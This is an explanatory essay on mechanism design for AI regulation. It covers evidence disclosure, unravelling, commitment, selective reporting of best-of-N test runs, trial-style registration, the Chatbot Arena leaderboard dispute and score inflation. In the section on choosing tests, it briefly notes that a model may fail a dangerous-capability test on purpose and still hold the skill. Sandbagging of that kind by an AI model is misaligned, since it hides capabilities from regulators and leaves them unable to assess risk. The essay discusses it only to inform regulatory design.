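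Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz show that a regulator with control over evidence can solve this problem with a coin toss. A developer can accept the restriction and show nothing, or it can apply for approval and have a coin toss determine which evaluation it must produce. The third developer can always comply. Each of the others fails half the time and then pays a penalty for breach. If approval is worth 1 and the restriction 0, a penalty of 1 is enough to deter them, which matches the inspection formula with p = ½.

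With large enough penalties, this method gets as much out of evidence as any rule could. The regulator asks for one randomly chosen item from everything the firm claims to hold. A plan f is then implementable if and only if

u(f(t), t) ≥ u(f(t′), t) whenever E(t′) ⊆ E(t),

so the regulator has to worry only about firms that hold everything the other type holds. Such firms could pose as the other type under any rule. But the penalties may have to be very large. A developer that claims 20 evaluations and has 19 gets caught one time in 20, so the penalty has to be at least 19 times what it would gain.

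Without control, the regulator can ask for a document but can't punish a breach, so it has to rely on its own decisions. Suppose that, with the same three developers, it can also suspend a model, and that every developer values suspension at 0, the restriction at 3 and approval at 4. If a developer claims to have both evaluations, the regulator tosses a coin to choose which one to ask for. It approves the model if the developer presents that evaluation and suspends it otherwise. A developer with only one evaluation that claimed to have both would get 4 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 2, so it does better by accepting the restriction.

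The regulator has to use the same coin toss to decide which evaluation to request and which to accept. If it requested one evaluation at random but approved anyone who showed either, both developers with only one evaluation would be approved.

The threat works because those developers have a restriction worth 3 to lose. Without the empty file or suspension, the restriction is the worst outcome. A developer that has only the cyber evaluation will then apply if the regulator might ask for it, because failure leaves the developer with the restriction it would have had anyway. The same goes for the biology developer. The regulator can't rule out both requests, so no lottery works. With control it could still use the coin toss, because a court would make failure worse than the restriction.

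This last example meets both of the conditions that made control worthless in the previous section. The restriction is a common worst outcome, and each document has a weakest type that could submit it. Control still matters here because normality fails, since the developer with two evaluations can't prove with one document that it has both.

### Lotteries that nobody plays

Normality alone doesn't make lotteries useless. Suppose each of three developers can either prove its type with one document or submit an empty file, and the regulator can't dictate which. The regulator wants to give developer 1 restriction A, developer 2 restriction B and developer 3 restriction C. The developers value the restrictions as follows.

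| | Restriction A | Restriction B | Restriction C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Developer 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Developer 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

If the regulator attaches any single restriction to an empty file, one of the developers values it at 3 and will hide its document to get it. If the regulator instead announces that it will choose among the three restrictions at random when a file is empty, each developer expects 5/3 from hiding its document and 2 from showing it. They all show their documents, so the regulator never holds the lottery.

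In the earlier example with a cyber and a biology developer, a lottery between the two restrictions failed because honesty gave each developer its worst outcome. Here honesty gives each developer its second choice, so the uncertain outcome of a lottery can be worse for the developer than being honest. The lottery is still a weak substitute for the power to refuse an empty file.

### When neither lotteries nor control help

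Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz combine these results to show that if normality holds, along with either the weakest-evidence-type condition or a common worst outcome, the regulator cannot carry out any additional plans by using lotteries or control.

Under normality, the regulator can ask each firm for its strongest item, so it doesn't need to choose documents at random. Either of the other two conditions then solves the problem of items the regulator didn't ask for, as in the previous section, so the regulator needs neither control nor a lottery to discourage empty files.

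Green and Laffont's nested range condition is enough for the combined result, so lotteries and control add nothing when it holds. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz point out in an appendix that the relation is nested exactly when each honest file proves everything its owner could prove, which gives normality. Since Green and Laffont's model contains only honest files, the condition also gives every file a weakest type, namely its owner.

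The paper doesn't extend its results from documents to declarations, so this step is an inference from them. Suppose the regulator stops collecting files and asks each firm to declare its type, and that a firm can declare type t only if it could have sent t's honest file. The regulator gives f(t) to any firm that declares t, where f is a plan that some evidence-contingent rule achieves, possibly with lotteries and control.

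Honesty is then optimal for the same reason as in Green and Laffont's theorem. A firm that can claim to be t could have copied t's behaviour under the original rule, whatever the regulator drew at random, and would not have gained by doing so. Truthful reporting-only rules can therefore achieve every plan that evidence-contingent rules achieve.

The assumption about who can make which declaration also isn't in the paper, and the conclusion depends on it. The certificate number from the first section would satisfy this assumption for one claim, if firms can't invent or borrow the numbers.

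## Regulators that cannot commit to a rule in advance

So far, the regulator has followed the rule it announced. It suspended models when files were empty and granted looser limits after clean inspections, even if by then it would have preferred to do something else. Many regulators can't commit to a rule this way. They collect whatever firms disclose, estimate how risky each firm is, and then do what seems best.

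Firms know this and choose what to disclose accordingly. In an *equilibrium*, each firm's file is its best choice given how the regulator will respond, and the regulator's estimates are correct given which firms send which files.

### Unravelling

Suppose five equally common kinds of developer have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each developer can prove its score with a signed evaluation or file nothing. The regulator sets each developer's maximum number of users in proportion to its estimate of that developer's score, so every developer wants a high estimate.

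A developer with a score of 100 will prove it, because the regulator would estimate a lower score if the developer stayed silent along with weaker ones. Developers at 80 are then the best of those left, so they prove their scores for the same reason, as do those at 60 and then those at 40. Only developers at 20 have nothing to gain from proof, and the regulator correctly treats silence as a score of 20.

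Economists call this *unravelling*, and Ben-Porath and colleagues trace it to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. The regulator only has to hold what Milgrom called sceptical beliefs, which means assuming the lowest score consistent with the file. It doesn't have to threaten anyone. If a developer that scores 60 proves only that it scores at least 40, the regulator treats its score as 40, so the developer does better by proving the 60. The regulator's assumption turns out to be right, so it has no reason to abandon it.

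The argument has several premises:

- Every developer can prove that it is at least as good as it is, and the regulator knows this.
- Proof is free, and nobody can forge it.
- Every developer wants a higher estimate.
- A higher estimate always brings better treatment.
- The regulator draws the right conclusion from silence.

Relaxing the second premise slightly changes the result only a little. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and proof costs a developer 0.05. Developers below 0.1 then stay silent, and the regulator estimates their quality at 0.05 on average. A developer at exactly 0.1 gains nothing by proving its quality, because it would get 0.1 minus the 0.05 cost, the same as if it stayed silent. The result can change much more if the other premises fail.

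### When the regulator can only approve or refuse

Suppose the regulator must approve or refuse each of these developers, and wants to approve those with scores above 50. If they all stay silent, their average score is 60, so the regulator approves them all, including those at 20 and 40. A developer at 100 could prove its score but would gain nothing, because it is already approved. Unravelling never starts, because a developer no longer gets better treatment when the regulator's estimate of its score rises.

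In a second equilibrium, the regulator refuses silent developers. Developers scoring 60, 80 or 100 prove their scores, and the regulator refuses the other two groups. A regulator that could commit would announce this rule, but one that can't might end up in either equilibrium.

If the regulator wanted only scores above 70, it would refuse a group of silent developers that averaged 60, and the developers at 80 and 100 would have to prove their scores to be approved. The bad equilibrium is therefore possible only if the regulator would approve developers when it knew nothing about them individually. A regime in which models go on sale unless the regulator objects could easily meet this condition.

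Hart, Kremer and Perry's 2017 work on evidence suggests a solution. They suppose that firms get a tiny bonus for revealing the truth, as Preusser (2022) explains in *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment*. With this bonus, the developers at 60, 80 and 100 file their evaluations because filing loses them nothing. Only those at 20 and 40 stay silent, so the regulator refuses silent developers. A small discount on the filing fee might have the same effect.

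### "We have no such test"

In Dye's model, introduced earlier, some firms have no evidence to show. Suppose each developer has a test result with probability q, regardless of the developer's quality, and quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. The regulator treats each developer according to its estimate of that developer's quality, so the treatment equals the estimate.

Let v be the regulator's estimate for a silent developer. A developer with a result above v shows it, and one with a result below v hides it. The silent group therefore consists of a share 1 − q of all developers that have no test, with average quality ½, and a share qv that are hiding a bad result, with average quality v/2. For the estimate to be right,

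v = [(1 − q) × ½ + qv × v/2] / [(1 − q) + qv].

Rearranging gives qv² + 2(1 − q)v − (1 − q) = 0, and the solution is

v = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − q).

The share of developers that stay silent also turns out to be exactly s.

| Chance of having a test (q) | Estimate for silent developers (v) | Share of developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
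| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

A developer with a terrible test result can claim to have no such test, and the regulator can't dismiss the claim because it is true of some developers. When half of developers have tests, the regulator treats a developer of quality 0 that makes this claim as if its quality were 0.41.

This hurts developers that really have no test. Their average quality is ½, but the regulator treats them as if it were 0.41, 0.24 or 0.09. Their total loss equals the total gain of the developers that hide test results, so the regulator's estimate matches the average quality of the silent group but is wrong for nearly every developer in it.

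A duty to test and keep the results raises q, the share of developers with a test, and so lowers the cut-off. Raising q from 50% to 90% lowers the cut-off from 0.41 to 0.24. Further reductions are harder because s is the square root of the share without a test. Once the cut-off is low, halving it requires cutting that share to about a quarter of its current level. For a cut-off of 0.05, about 99.7% of developers must have a test. The few without one through no fault of their own are then in a very bad position, so the duty should come with an easy way to get tested late.

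A laboratory could remove the excuse by publishing the names of the developers it has tested, without the results. The regulator would know that those on the list have something to show, and their silence would unravel. The others would get an estimate of ½. (They might then prefer not to be tested, a problem for the next section.)

Silence can also become more damaging over time. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a 2003 model by Shin in which a company's manager may receive proof of each project's outcome at any of several dates. The manager announces successes at once and hides failures. The longer the company says nothing about a project, the more investors suspect that it failed, so the share price falls. A regulator that expects test results to arrive over several months could reason the same way.

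### When commitment adds nothing

Committing in advance to treat silence as a zero can make the regulator in Dye's model worse off. Every developer with a test would show it, but the regulator would badly misjudge those without one. If the regulator's loss is the square of its error and q is 0.9, its average loss is 0.033 under this rule, compared with 0.019 if it treats silence as 0.24 and lets some developers hide their tests.

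More generally, suppose the regulator commits to treating silence as x and takes proven results at face value. Its average loss is

(1 − q)[1/12 + (½ − x)²] + qx³/3.

The first part comes from developers without tests, and the second from developers that hide bad results. Setting the derivative to zero gives qx² + 2(1 − q)x − (1 − q) = 0, the same equation as before. So if the regulator could commit in advance, it would do best to treat silence as it would have without committing.

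This happens because a small increase in x changes the behaviour only of developers with quality very close to x, and they get almost the same treatment whether they stay silent or not. The regulator therefore only has to consider the developers that are already silent, and the best treatment for them as a group equals their average quality.

Commitment would matter if the regulator cared only about being exactly right. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, firms have values from 1 to 1,000. Firms at 1,000 can't prove anything and are twice as common as firms at any other value. Without commitment, the regulator guesses 1,000, the most likely value, when it sees no proof. Nobody then shows any proof, and the regulator is right 2 times in 1,001. If it commits to guessing 0 when it sees no proof, every firm that can prove its value does so, and the regulator is right 999 times in 1,001.

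Several theorems give conditions under which the regulator does as well in some equilibrium without commitment as it would under the best rule it could commit to. Glazer and Rubinstein proved the first in papers of 2004 and 2006, and Hart, Kremer and Perry proved another in 2017. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extended the result to several firms and to some firms that want opposite things.

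| Theorem | What firms want | Evidence | The regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glazer and Rubinstein | all want approval | no restriction | chooses between two outcomes |
| Hart, Kremer and Perry | all types have the same preferences | normality | uses no lotteries, and always does worse the further it moves from its best treatment in either direction |
| Ben-Porath and colleagues | all types of a firm have the same preferences, or some have exactly the reverse | normality | weighs the outcome's own costs and benefits against the firm's payoff, with a weight that depends on the firm's type |

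The third description of the regulator includes the squared-error case.

Ben-Porath and colleagues explain their result by asking how commitment could improve on an equilibrium in which the regulator treats a group of firms alike. Suppose all the firms want better treatment. If one is better than average, both it and the regulator want it to be treated differently from the rest. But the firm must lack proof of its quality, and a promise from the regulator doesn't provide any. A firm that is worse than average may be hiding proof of this. The regulator could promise to reward it for revealing that proof, but the reward would be better treatment, and the regulator wants the proof in order to treat the firm worse.

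The second half of this argument assumes that a confession is useful only for deciding how to treat the firm that makes it. If the regulator also wants incident reports so that it can warn other developers, it may well want to promise leniency in return. It then has to be able to commit to that promise, because once it has the report it would prefer to be strict.

The theorem for several firms also applies when a regulator has only one place to allocate. Suppose three developers want the only slot for fast review, their qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they have test results with probability 50%, 90% and 99% respectively. If they show no results, the regulator estimates their qualities at 0.41, 0.24 and 0.09. The best rule gives the slot to the first developer unless one of the others proves a quality above 0.41, in which case it goes to whichever developer proves the highest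 quality. This rule favours the developer least likely to have a test result, but the regulator doesn't need to commit to it because its own estimates lead it to the same choice.

### When firms want different things

The cyber and biology developers from the section on control over documents show how commitment can become valuable. Each preferred the restriction aimed at the other's risk, and the regulator got both to file their logs by threatening to suspend any developer with an empty file. If the regulator can't commit and would never want to carry out a suspension, the threat isn't credible and at least one developer hides its log. The developers disagree about the restrictions but both dislike suspension most, so their preferences are neither identical nor exactly opposite.

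Even agreement about which outcomes are better isn't always enough. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) gives an example that can be applied to licences. One developer has a clean record but no document to prove it, and the other has an incident record that it can hide.

| | Refusal | Limited licence | Full licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer's payoff | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second developer's payoff | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
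| Regulator's payoff with the first | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Regulator's payoff with the second | 1 | −0.1 | −1 |

Suppose the regulator faces the first developer with probability 40%. If it can't commit, it will refuse any developer that shows an incident record, so the second developer hides the record. The regulator then can't tell the two apart, and its best option is to give both a limited licence, for an average payoff of 1.54.

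With commitment, the regulator can promise a limited licence to any developer that shows an incident record, and a 70% chance of a full licence and a 30% chance of refusal to any developer that doesn't. The second developer's expected payoff is 0.7 either way, so it is willing to show the record. This raises the regulator's average payoff to 1.58. The regulator can reward disclosure with a guaranteed outcome instead of a better licence, because the second developer dislikes the gamble more than the first does.

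If the regulator made the gamble even slightly more attractive, the second developer would hide its record, and the regulator's payoff would drop suddenly. Hancart proves that when a firm has finitely many strategies, commitment can be valuable only if the regulator's payoff drops suddenly in this way near the best rule.

### Which equilibrium?

The theorems show that a good equilibrium exists, but don't rule out bad ones. In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) asks how much a regulator can guarantee itself in the worst case when firms make declarations without evidence and all want the same treatment. If the regulator fully commits to a rule, firms tell the truth only when lying would serve them equally well. They might then answer at random, so the regulator can't count on learning anything.

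A rule that decides only some cases can do better. Suppose a fixed rule decides half the cases, and an official who does what seems best decides the other half. The rule is lenient to firms that declare themselves safe and strict to those that declare themselves risky. Firms will make both declarations only if they expect the same treatment overall from each, so the official must be lenient to firms that declare themselves risky and strict to the others. The official will do this only if certain that the firms declaring themselves risky are actually safe and the others are actually risky. Every firm therefore makes the false declaration, and the official can infer from it whether the firm is safe or risky.

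The fixed rule in this example gets every case wrong. Iakovlev's best schemes leave most decisions to a rule that makes good use of firms' declarations, and leave a few to officials. Firms might still all make the same declaration, and no scheme of this kind can prevent that. Evidence gives the regulator a more reliable basis for decisions, because a firm with a good test result can gain from showing it and a firm without one can't copy it.

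### When firms choose how much risk to take

The theorems in the table take each firm's quality as given. Preusser studies a firm that can influence its quality before it files. The firm secretly chooses how widely its quality can vary around a fixed average, and a wider spread costs more. It then learns its quality and can either prove it or file nothing.

Suppose a developer's average quality is 0.5, and approving it is worth its quality minus 0.6 to the regulator. A regulator that can't commit approves any proven quality of 0.6 or more. If spreading out its results costs the developer very little, it arranges to reach exactly 0.6 five times in six and 0 otherwise. The regulator then approves it five times in six and gains nothing from any approval.

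If the regulator commits to approving only a quality of 1, the developer takes a gamble that yields 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The regulator gains 0.4 from each approval, or 0.2 on average. But it must be willing to refuse a developer with a quality of 0.9, even though it would like to approve it.

Preusser proves that when a wider spread of quality always costs the firm something, a regulator without commitment does no better than if it never consulted the firm. This assumes that the regulator believes any hard proof it sees, however unexpected. With commitment, the best rule always refuses some firms that the regulator would like to approve. It may also approve some very bad ones with some probability. This makes failure less bad for the firm, which might otherwise settle for average quality when a wider spread is expensive. Preusser considers it unrealistic for a judge to make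 a similar commitment to convict defendants who are probably innocent. An AI regulator would surely find it hard to approve a model that it knew to be dangerous.

Firms can also take too much risk when bad results are easy to hide. In a 2018 model by Ben-Porath and colleagues, a manager secretly chooses a project, may later be able to prove how it turned out, and cares only about the share price before everyone learns the result. One project is worth 4 for certain, and another is worth 6 or 0 with equal probability. If investors expect the safe project, they price a company that reports nothing at 4. The manager can then switch to the risky project, announce a result of 6 and hide a result of 0. If the manager has proof with probability q, switching raises the expected price to 4 + q, even though it lowers the project's average value from 4 to 3. In models of this kind, the chosen project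 can be worth little more than half as much as the best one available.

Hidden investment doesn't always make commitment valuable. In an example from Hancart, a firm can secretly invest to double its productivity, but the regulator gains nothing from committing to a rule in advance because its payoff has no sudden drop.

### Do people understand silence?

All of these equilibria assume that the regulator draws the right conclusion when a firm shows nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. Senders had private information that they could disclose or withhold, and receivers responded to what they saw. Participants earned cash amounts that depended partly on their own decisions and partly on other people's.

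Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information, as the theory predicts. But many receivers weren't sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

In the example with five scores, suppose the regulator treats silence as a 45 instead of a 20. Developers who scored 20 or 40 then stay silent. Their true average is 30, so the regulator overestimates them by 15 points on average. Those who scored 40 also hide a result they would have shown to a more sceptical regulator.

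An AI regulator employs specialists, who may be more suspicious than people playing a short game for cash. But it deals with few developers and may never find out what a missing file contained, so it gets little feedback that might correct its mistakes. A fixed instruction to treat a missing evaluation as a failed one would make its decisions depend less on how well its staff interpret silence. It would also penalize developers that really have no test to submit.

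## Test results that are noisy, repeatable and chosen by the firm

A regulator that treats a missing evaluation as a failed one still has to decide how much to trust a passed one. An unsafe model can pass by luck, so a pass is weaker evidence than the documents in earlier sections, which ruled out every developer that couldn't present them. The developer can also rerun the test if it dislikes the result, and it often chooses which runs the regulator sees.

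### The best of 20 runs

Suppose half of all developers have safe models, and a safe model passes a test 90% of the time while an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. A regulator that sees one pass from one run can then be 90% sure that the model is safe.

Now suppose the developer can run the test 20 times and show only its best run. An unsafe model fails all 20 runs with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so its developer can show a pass about 88% of the time. The developer of a safe model can almost always show one. The ratio of these two probabilities is only about 1.1 to 1, down from 9 to 1 with a single run, so a regulator who sees a pass can be only 53% sure that the model is safe.

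The developer has omitted its failed runs but forged nothing, and its file looks the same as that of a developer that ran the test once and passed.

The regulator recovers the information if it learns about every run. Each pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9, and each failure divides them by 9. If the odds start out even, they end up at

9^(passes − failures) to 1.

| What the regulator knows | Odds that the model is safe |
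|---|---|
| One run, which the model passed | 9 to 1 |
| One pass, the best of 20 runs | 1.1 to 1 |
| One failure, then a pass | 1 to 1 |
| Two failures, then a pass | 1 to 9 |
| 11 passes and 9 failures | 81 to 1 |

With a full count, it doesn't matter that the developer decides when to stop. Suppose the regulator approves any model once its passes outnumber its failures, and the developer can keep testing for as long as it likes. A safe model will eventually be approved. An unsafe one has only a one in nine chance of ever being approved, because it fails more often than it passes. Approval therefore still favours "safe" by 9 to 1, as a pass in a single honest run does. If the regulator requires two more passes than failures, the ratio rises to 81 to 1.

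A regulator can get a full count by requiring *registration* before testing. The developer files the exact version of the model, the test, the number of runs and the pass mark. The regulator then counts any registered run without a result as a failure, so the developer gains nothing by hiding failures. Registration does the same job as the sequence numbers on a laboratory's reports, but it also covers tests that the developer runs itself.

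The developer might still rehearse in secret and register only when it expects to pass. If each run draws new questions, rehearsing doesn't help an unsafe model, which still has only a 10% chance of passing the registered run even after passing in rehearsal. But if the questions stay the same, a developer can try 20 slightly different versions of its model and register one that happens to suit them. Registration therefore works better when the questions are new each time or when someone other than the developer keeps a record of the runs.

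Medicine introduced registration to address a similar problem. A drug company could run several trials and publish only the ones that went well, and doctors couldn't tell how many others there had been. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. Readers can now notice when a registered trial's results are missing, and can compare what the researchers planned to measure with what they published. But registration doesn't force anyone to publish results, so someone has to chase the missing ones. AI developers could also evade registration more easily than drug companies, because a trial involves hospitals and patients, while a developer can run an evaluation overnight on its own computers.

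### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Something close to the best-of-20 problem has already occurred in AI, on a public ranking called Chatbot Arena. Users compare answers from different models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some providers could privately test several variants of a model there and publish only the one with the highest score, and that one provider tested 27.

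In a simulation in the paper, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because its provider submits several variants and keeps the best, while the stronger family gets only one submission. The size of the effect depends on how noisy the scores are. If 27 variants are equally good and their measured scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

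LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, rejected some of the paper's figures. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it says that open models make up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%, and that the paper's figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma. It also disputes the claim that private testing can raise a score by more than 100 points, saying that the numbers in the original plot had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. According to the news site The Decoder, the company also denied that submitting several variants automatically gives a provider an advantage, but was reviewing some of the paper's recommendations.

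The company's main defence was that it publishes a score only for the model that a provider releases. The blogger Simon Willison replied that this misses the most interesting point, which is that providers can submit dozens of models and use the scores to choose which one to release. He seems to be right. The company's corrections affect the size of the distortion, but its publication policy doesn't stop providers from selecting a lucky variant. Ranking released models only on votes cast after their release would remove the luck, and a variant that voters really did prefer would keep its lead.

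### Which test should the regulator give?

A regulator that runs the tests itself can count the runs, but it has to decide which test to give. Ball and Kattwinkel study a regulator with several pass–fail tests. The developer reports its type, the regulator chooses a test in response, and the developer privately decides whether to try. If it tries, a developer of type t passes test τ with probability π(τ|t). Any developer can fail on purpose, and the regulator can't tell whether a failure was deliberate. A model that fails a test for a dangerous skill may therefore still have the skill.

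Ball and Kattwinkel call test τ *more discerning* than test ψ for type t if the regulator can use τ to imitate ψ in a way that is fair to t and no better for anyone else. The regulator gives τ, then counts a pass as a pass on ψ with probability k₁ and a failure as a pass on ψ with probability k₀, where k₀ is no larger than k₁. The two requirements are

π(τ|t)k₁ + [1 − π(τ|t)]k₀ = π(ψ|t), and

π(τ|t′)k₁ + [1 − π(τ|t′)]k₀ ≤ π(ψ|t′) for every other type t′.

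Suppose τ is the test that safe models pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10%, and ψ is a weaker test with pass rates of 60% and 30%. The regulator can give τ and ignore one pass in three. Safe models then pass 60% of the time, as they would on ψ, but unsafe ones pass only 6.7% of the time instead of 30%.

Ball and Kattwinkel prove that a regulator can achieve everything it could with one test for type t by using a test that is more discerning for t. If each type has a test that is more discerning for it than all the others, the regulator can decide in advance to give that test to any developer claiming to be that type, regardless of the regulator's goals or developers' preferences. Any other assignment of tests would fail for some combination of goals and preferences.

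There may be no single best test for identifying a type. Suppose safe models pass each of two tests 90% of the time. Models with dangerous cyber skills pass the first test 10% of the time and the second 60% of the time, while models with dangerous biological skills pass the first 60% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Neither test is better for identifying safe models, and the regulator may need to pick one at random. Suppose also that approval is worth 1 to a developer, a limited licence 0.4 and failure 0. If the regulator always used the same test, one of the dangerous developers would be tempted to apply for approval, because a 60% chance of passing is worth 0.6, more than the limited licence. If the regulator picks either test with equal probability, each dangerous developer's model passes only 35% of the time, so the developer does better with the limited licence.

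### Authentication rates

When every type has a most discerning test, the *authentication rate*, α(t′|t), summarizes what the tests can do for each pair of types. It is the probability that type t passes the test meant for type t′. It serves the same purpose as the imitation relation, but is a probability instead of a yes or no.

Suppose honest developers always pass their own tests. Ball and Kattwinkel show that the rates then come from most discerning tests exactly when

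α(t₃|t₁) ≥ α(t₃|t₂) × α(t₂|t₁) for any three types.

The rate at which t₁ passes as t₃ must be at least the product of the rates at which t₁ passes as t₂ and t₂ passes as t₃. If every rate is 0 or 1, this is Green and Laffont's nested range condition.

In a simple case that meets the condition, each type has its own certificate, and the regulator's software misses a mismatch with probability ε. If ε is 5%, the condition compares 0.05 with 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so it holds easily.

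Random checks also help in the earlier example with risk scores, where small lies always got through and added up. Suppose instead that a one-point lie gets through 37% of the time, a two-point lie 14% of the time, and each further point multiplies the chance by 0.37. The condition then holds, because two one-point lies both get through with probability 0.37 × 0.37, or about 0.14, the same as a single two-point lie.

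Ball and Kattwinkel use rates like these to work out what a seller should charge when a buyer that fails the check gets nothing and pays nothing. Suppose a regulator sells licences to every developer that values one at 1 or more. With no checks, everyone pays 1. With these checks, the fee can rise to 1.37 for a developer that values the licence at 2 and 2.14 for one that values it at 3. The developer that values it at 3 keeps 0.86 if it is honest. If it claimed to value the licence at 2, it would gain 1.63 when it passed the check, but it would pass only 37% of the time, for an average gain of 0.60.

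### When the developer chooses how to search

In the models above, the regulator chooses the test, but developers often choose it themselves without knowing exactly what they will find. Ben-Porath and colleagues (2026) model a developer that knows its type and chooses among several ways of looking for evidence. The search produces a random set of pieces of evidence, and the developer shows one of them.

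The most general procedure has seven steps. The developer reports its type, the regulator recommends a search, the developer carries out a search and reports what it found, the regulator asks for an item, the developer shows one, and the regulator decides. The paper's first theorem concerns a version of normality, the condition that every set a search might produce contains one item that proves as much as the whole set. Under this condition, the regulator can always ask for that item, so the procedure can skip the developer's report of what it found and the regulator's request for a particular item.

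When a test is run repeatedly, the theorem implies that the regulator should ask for all the results, because the full set proves everything that any part of it could. But a developer can still remove its failures and present the rest as the full set, so a regulator without a separate count of the runs can use only the passes as evidence.

Without normality, the best item to ask for may not be the one that identifies the developer. In an example adapted from the paper, the first developer's search always produces an internal log, and half the time it also produces a certificate. The second developer's search produces only the certificate. The first developer prefers licence A and the second prefers licence B. The regulator wants to give the second developer licence A, and to give the first developer each licence half the time. It can do this by giving licence A for a certificate and licence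 B for a log, since the first developer will show the certificate whenever it has one. If the regulator asked for the log instead, it could identify the first developer for certain, but it could not carry out this plan. It would have to offer licence A to get the log from a developer that also had a certificate, and the first developer would then claim to have both items every time and so always get licence A.

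The developer may also choose how noisy its test is. Suppose a model has a true safety score of 60, and its developer can use any test whose results average 60 or less. A steady test gives 60 every time, while a volatile one gives 80 three times in four and 0 otherwise. If the regulator approves scores of 80 and above, the developer will choose the volatile test, which gives it a 75% chance of approval.

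Another of the paper's theorems shows that the regulator loses nothing by asking for the more informative test, which here is the steady one. When the steady test gives a 60, the regulator can reproduce the volatile test by randomly treating the score as 80 with probability ¾ and as 0 otherwise. This gives other developers no new opportunity. For example, a developer with a true score of 50 could arrange to get a 60 five times in six, so the regulator would treat its score as 80 five times in eight. But the developer could already get an 80 that often with a volatile test of its own.

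The steady test doesn't remove the reason to gamble, though. If refusal is the worst that can happen, any rule that always approves models at 80 must give models at 60 at least a 75% chance of approval, because their developers can gamble on scoring 80. To avoid this, the regulator has to choose the test or make a score of 0 worse for the developer than a refusal.

### When to ask for another test

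A good result can become outdated, for instance if the developer changes the model, so the regulator has to decide when to ask for a new one. Developers may also report at other times. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) is motivated by American liver transplants, where sicker patients get priority. Transplant centres must update the sickest patients' scores every seven days, and other patients' scores every month, three months or year, depending on the group. Centres can also update early. The paper describes a 2021 analysis by Gordon and colleagues, which found that centres promptly reported changes that raised a patient's priority but held back changes that lowered it until the end of the reporting period.

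In the paper's setup, applied here to AI, a regulator decides at the end of two periods whether to approve an AI model. The regulator wants to approve the model if it is safe at that point, while the developer always wants approval. In each period the developer can pay for a test that reveals whether the model is currently safe, and sometimes it learns this for free. The developer can hide a result but can't invent one.

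If the regulator could ignore the developer's incentives, its requests for tests would not depend on whether the first result was good or bad. When tests are neither very cheap nor very expensive, it would ask for a test in the second period only if it received no result in the first. A developer can exploit this schedule by testing early without being asked, then reporting a good result to avoid the second test or withholding a bad one.

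Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez prove that when the developer gains from this trick, the regulator should ask for a second test after a good result or no result, but not after a bad one. It should then approve the model only if the second result is good. The developer no longer gains by testing early, because a good result doesn't free it from the second test. After a bad first result, the regulator can save the cost of a second test, since the model is probably still unsafe and the developer will volunteer any good news it finds.

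For example, suppose the model starts out safe with probability 80% and has an 80% chance of staying as it is. Half the time, the developer learns for free whether the model is safe. Approval is worth 1 to the developer, a correct decision is worth 1 to the regulator, and each test costs each of them 0.12. Under the first schedule, the developer tests early and the regulator makes the right decision 82% of the time. Under the second, the regulator is right 99% of the time and the developer runs 0.9 tests on average instead of one. If tests cost the regulator much more and the developer had no reason to test early, the regulator might do better to approve the model after one good result.

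### Scores that cost money to inflate

Repeated testing is also costly, and a regulator can use this. In *Score-based mechanisms*, a preliminary draft, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) study firms that can raise their scores above their true score, t, at a cost that increases with the gap. The regulator wants to approve only firms with t of at least 0.

Suppose scores run from −10 to 10, approval is worth 1, and each point of inflation costs 0.2. A developer will then inflate its score by at most five points, so the regulator should set the pass mark at 5. Developers with true scores between 0 and 5 inflate their scores to 5, and those above 5 pass honestly. Those below 0 don't inflate, because reaching 5 would cost more than approval is worth. The regulator approves exactly the models it wants to, even though many of the scores are false.

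This method works only if a developer with a true score of 0 can't afford to reach the top of the scale. If inflating a score by one point cost 0.05, such a developer could afford 20 points, and no pass mark on the scale would be high enough. Even when the method works, acceptable developers spend money on inflating their scores, and one with a true score of 0 spends the full value of approval.

Perez-Richet and Skreta also prove that the regulator gains nothing by basing its decision on a declaration as well as the score if there are only two outcomes and the regulator doesn't choose at random which score to request.

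A regulator that can't count a developer's runs can use the same approach by demanding many passes. In the first example, a safe model needs 1.1 runs on average for each pass, and an unsafe one needs 10. Suppose a run costs €100,000 and approval is worth €50 million. If the regulator demands 51 passes, the developer of an unsafe model expects to pay €51 million and won't start, while the developer of a safe model expects to pay €5.7 million. The approach again relies on fresh questions, since a model that has passed a fixed test once may pass it 50 more times with little risk of failing.

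### Licences as bets on test data

The regulator can also charge a fee for each attempt. In the model of *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, an AI provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence sets how much the provider can earn, up to a cap, based on its test data. The regulator wants every compliant provider to expect a profit from at least one licence, and non-compliant providers to expect no profit from any, so that they stay out.

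Suppose a licence is worth 250 if the model passes the test from the first example and nothing if it fails. The expected value is 25 for an unsafe model and 225 for a safe one, so a fee of 30 deters only providers of unsafe models. Repeated attempts don't change this if the provider pays the fee each time, because 20 runs of an unsafe model would cost 600 for an 88% chance of earning 250. But if a single fee covered all 20 runs, the provider of an unsafe model would expect a profit of 190.

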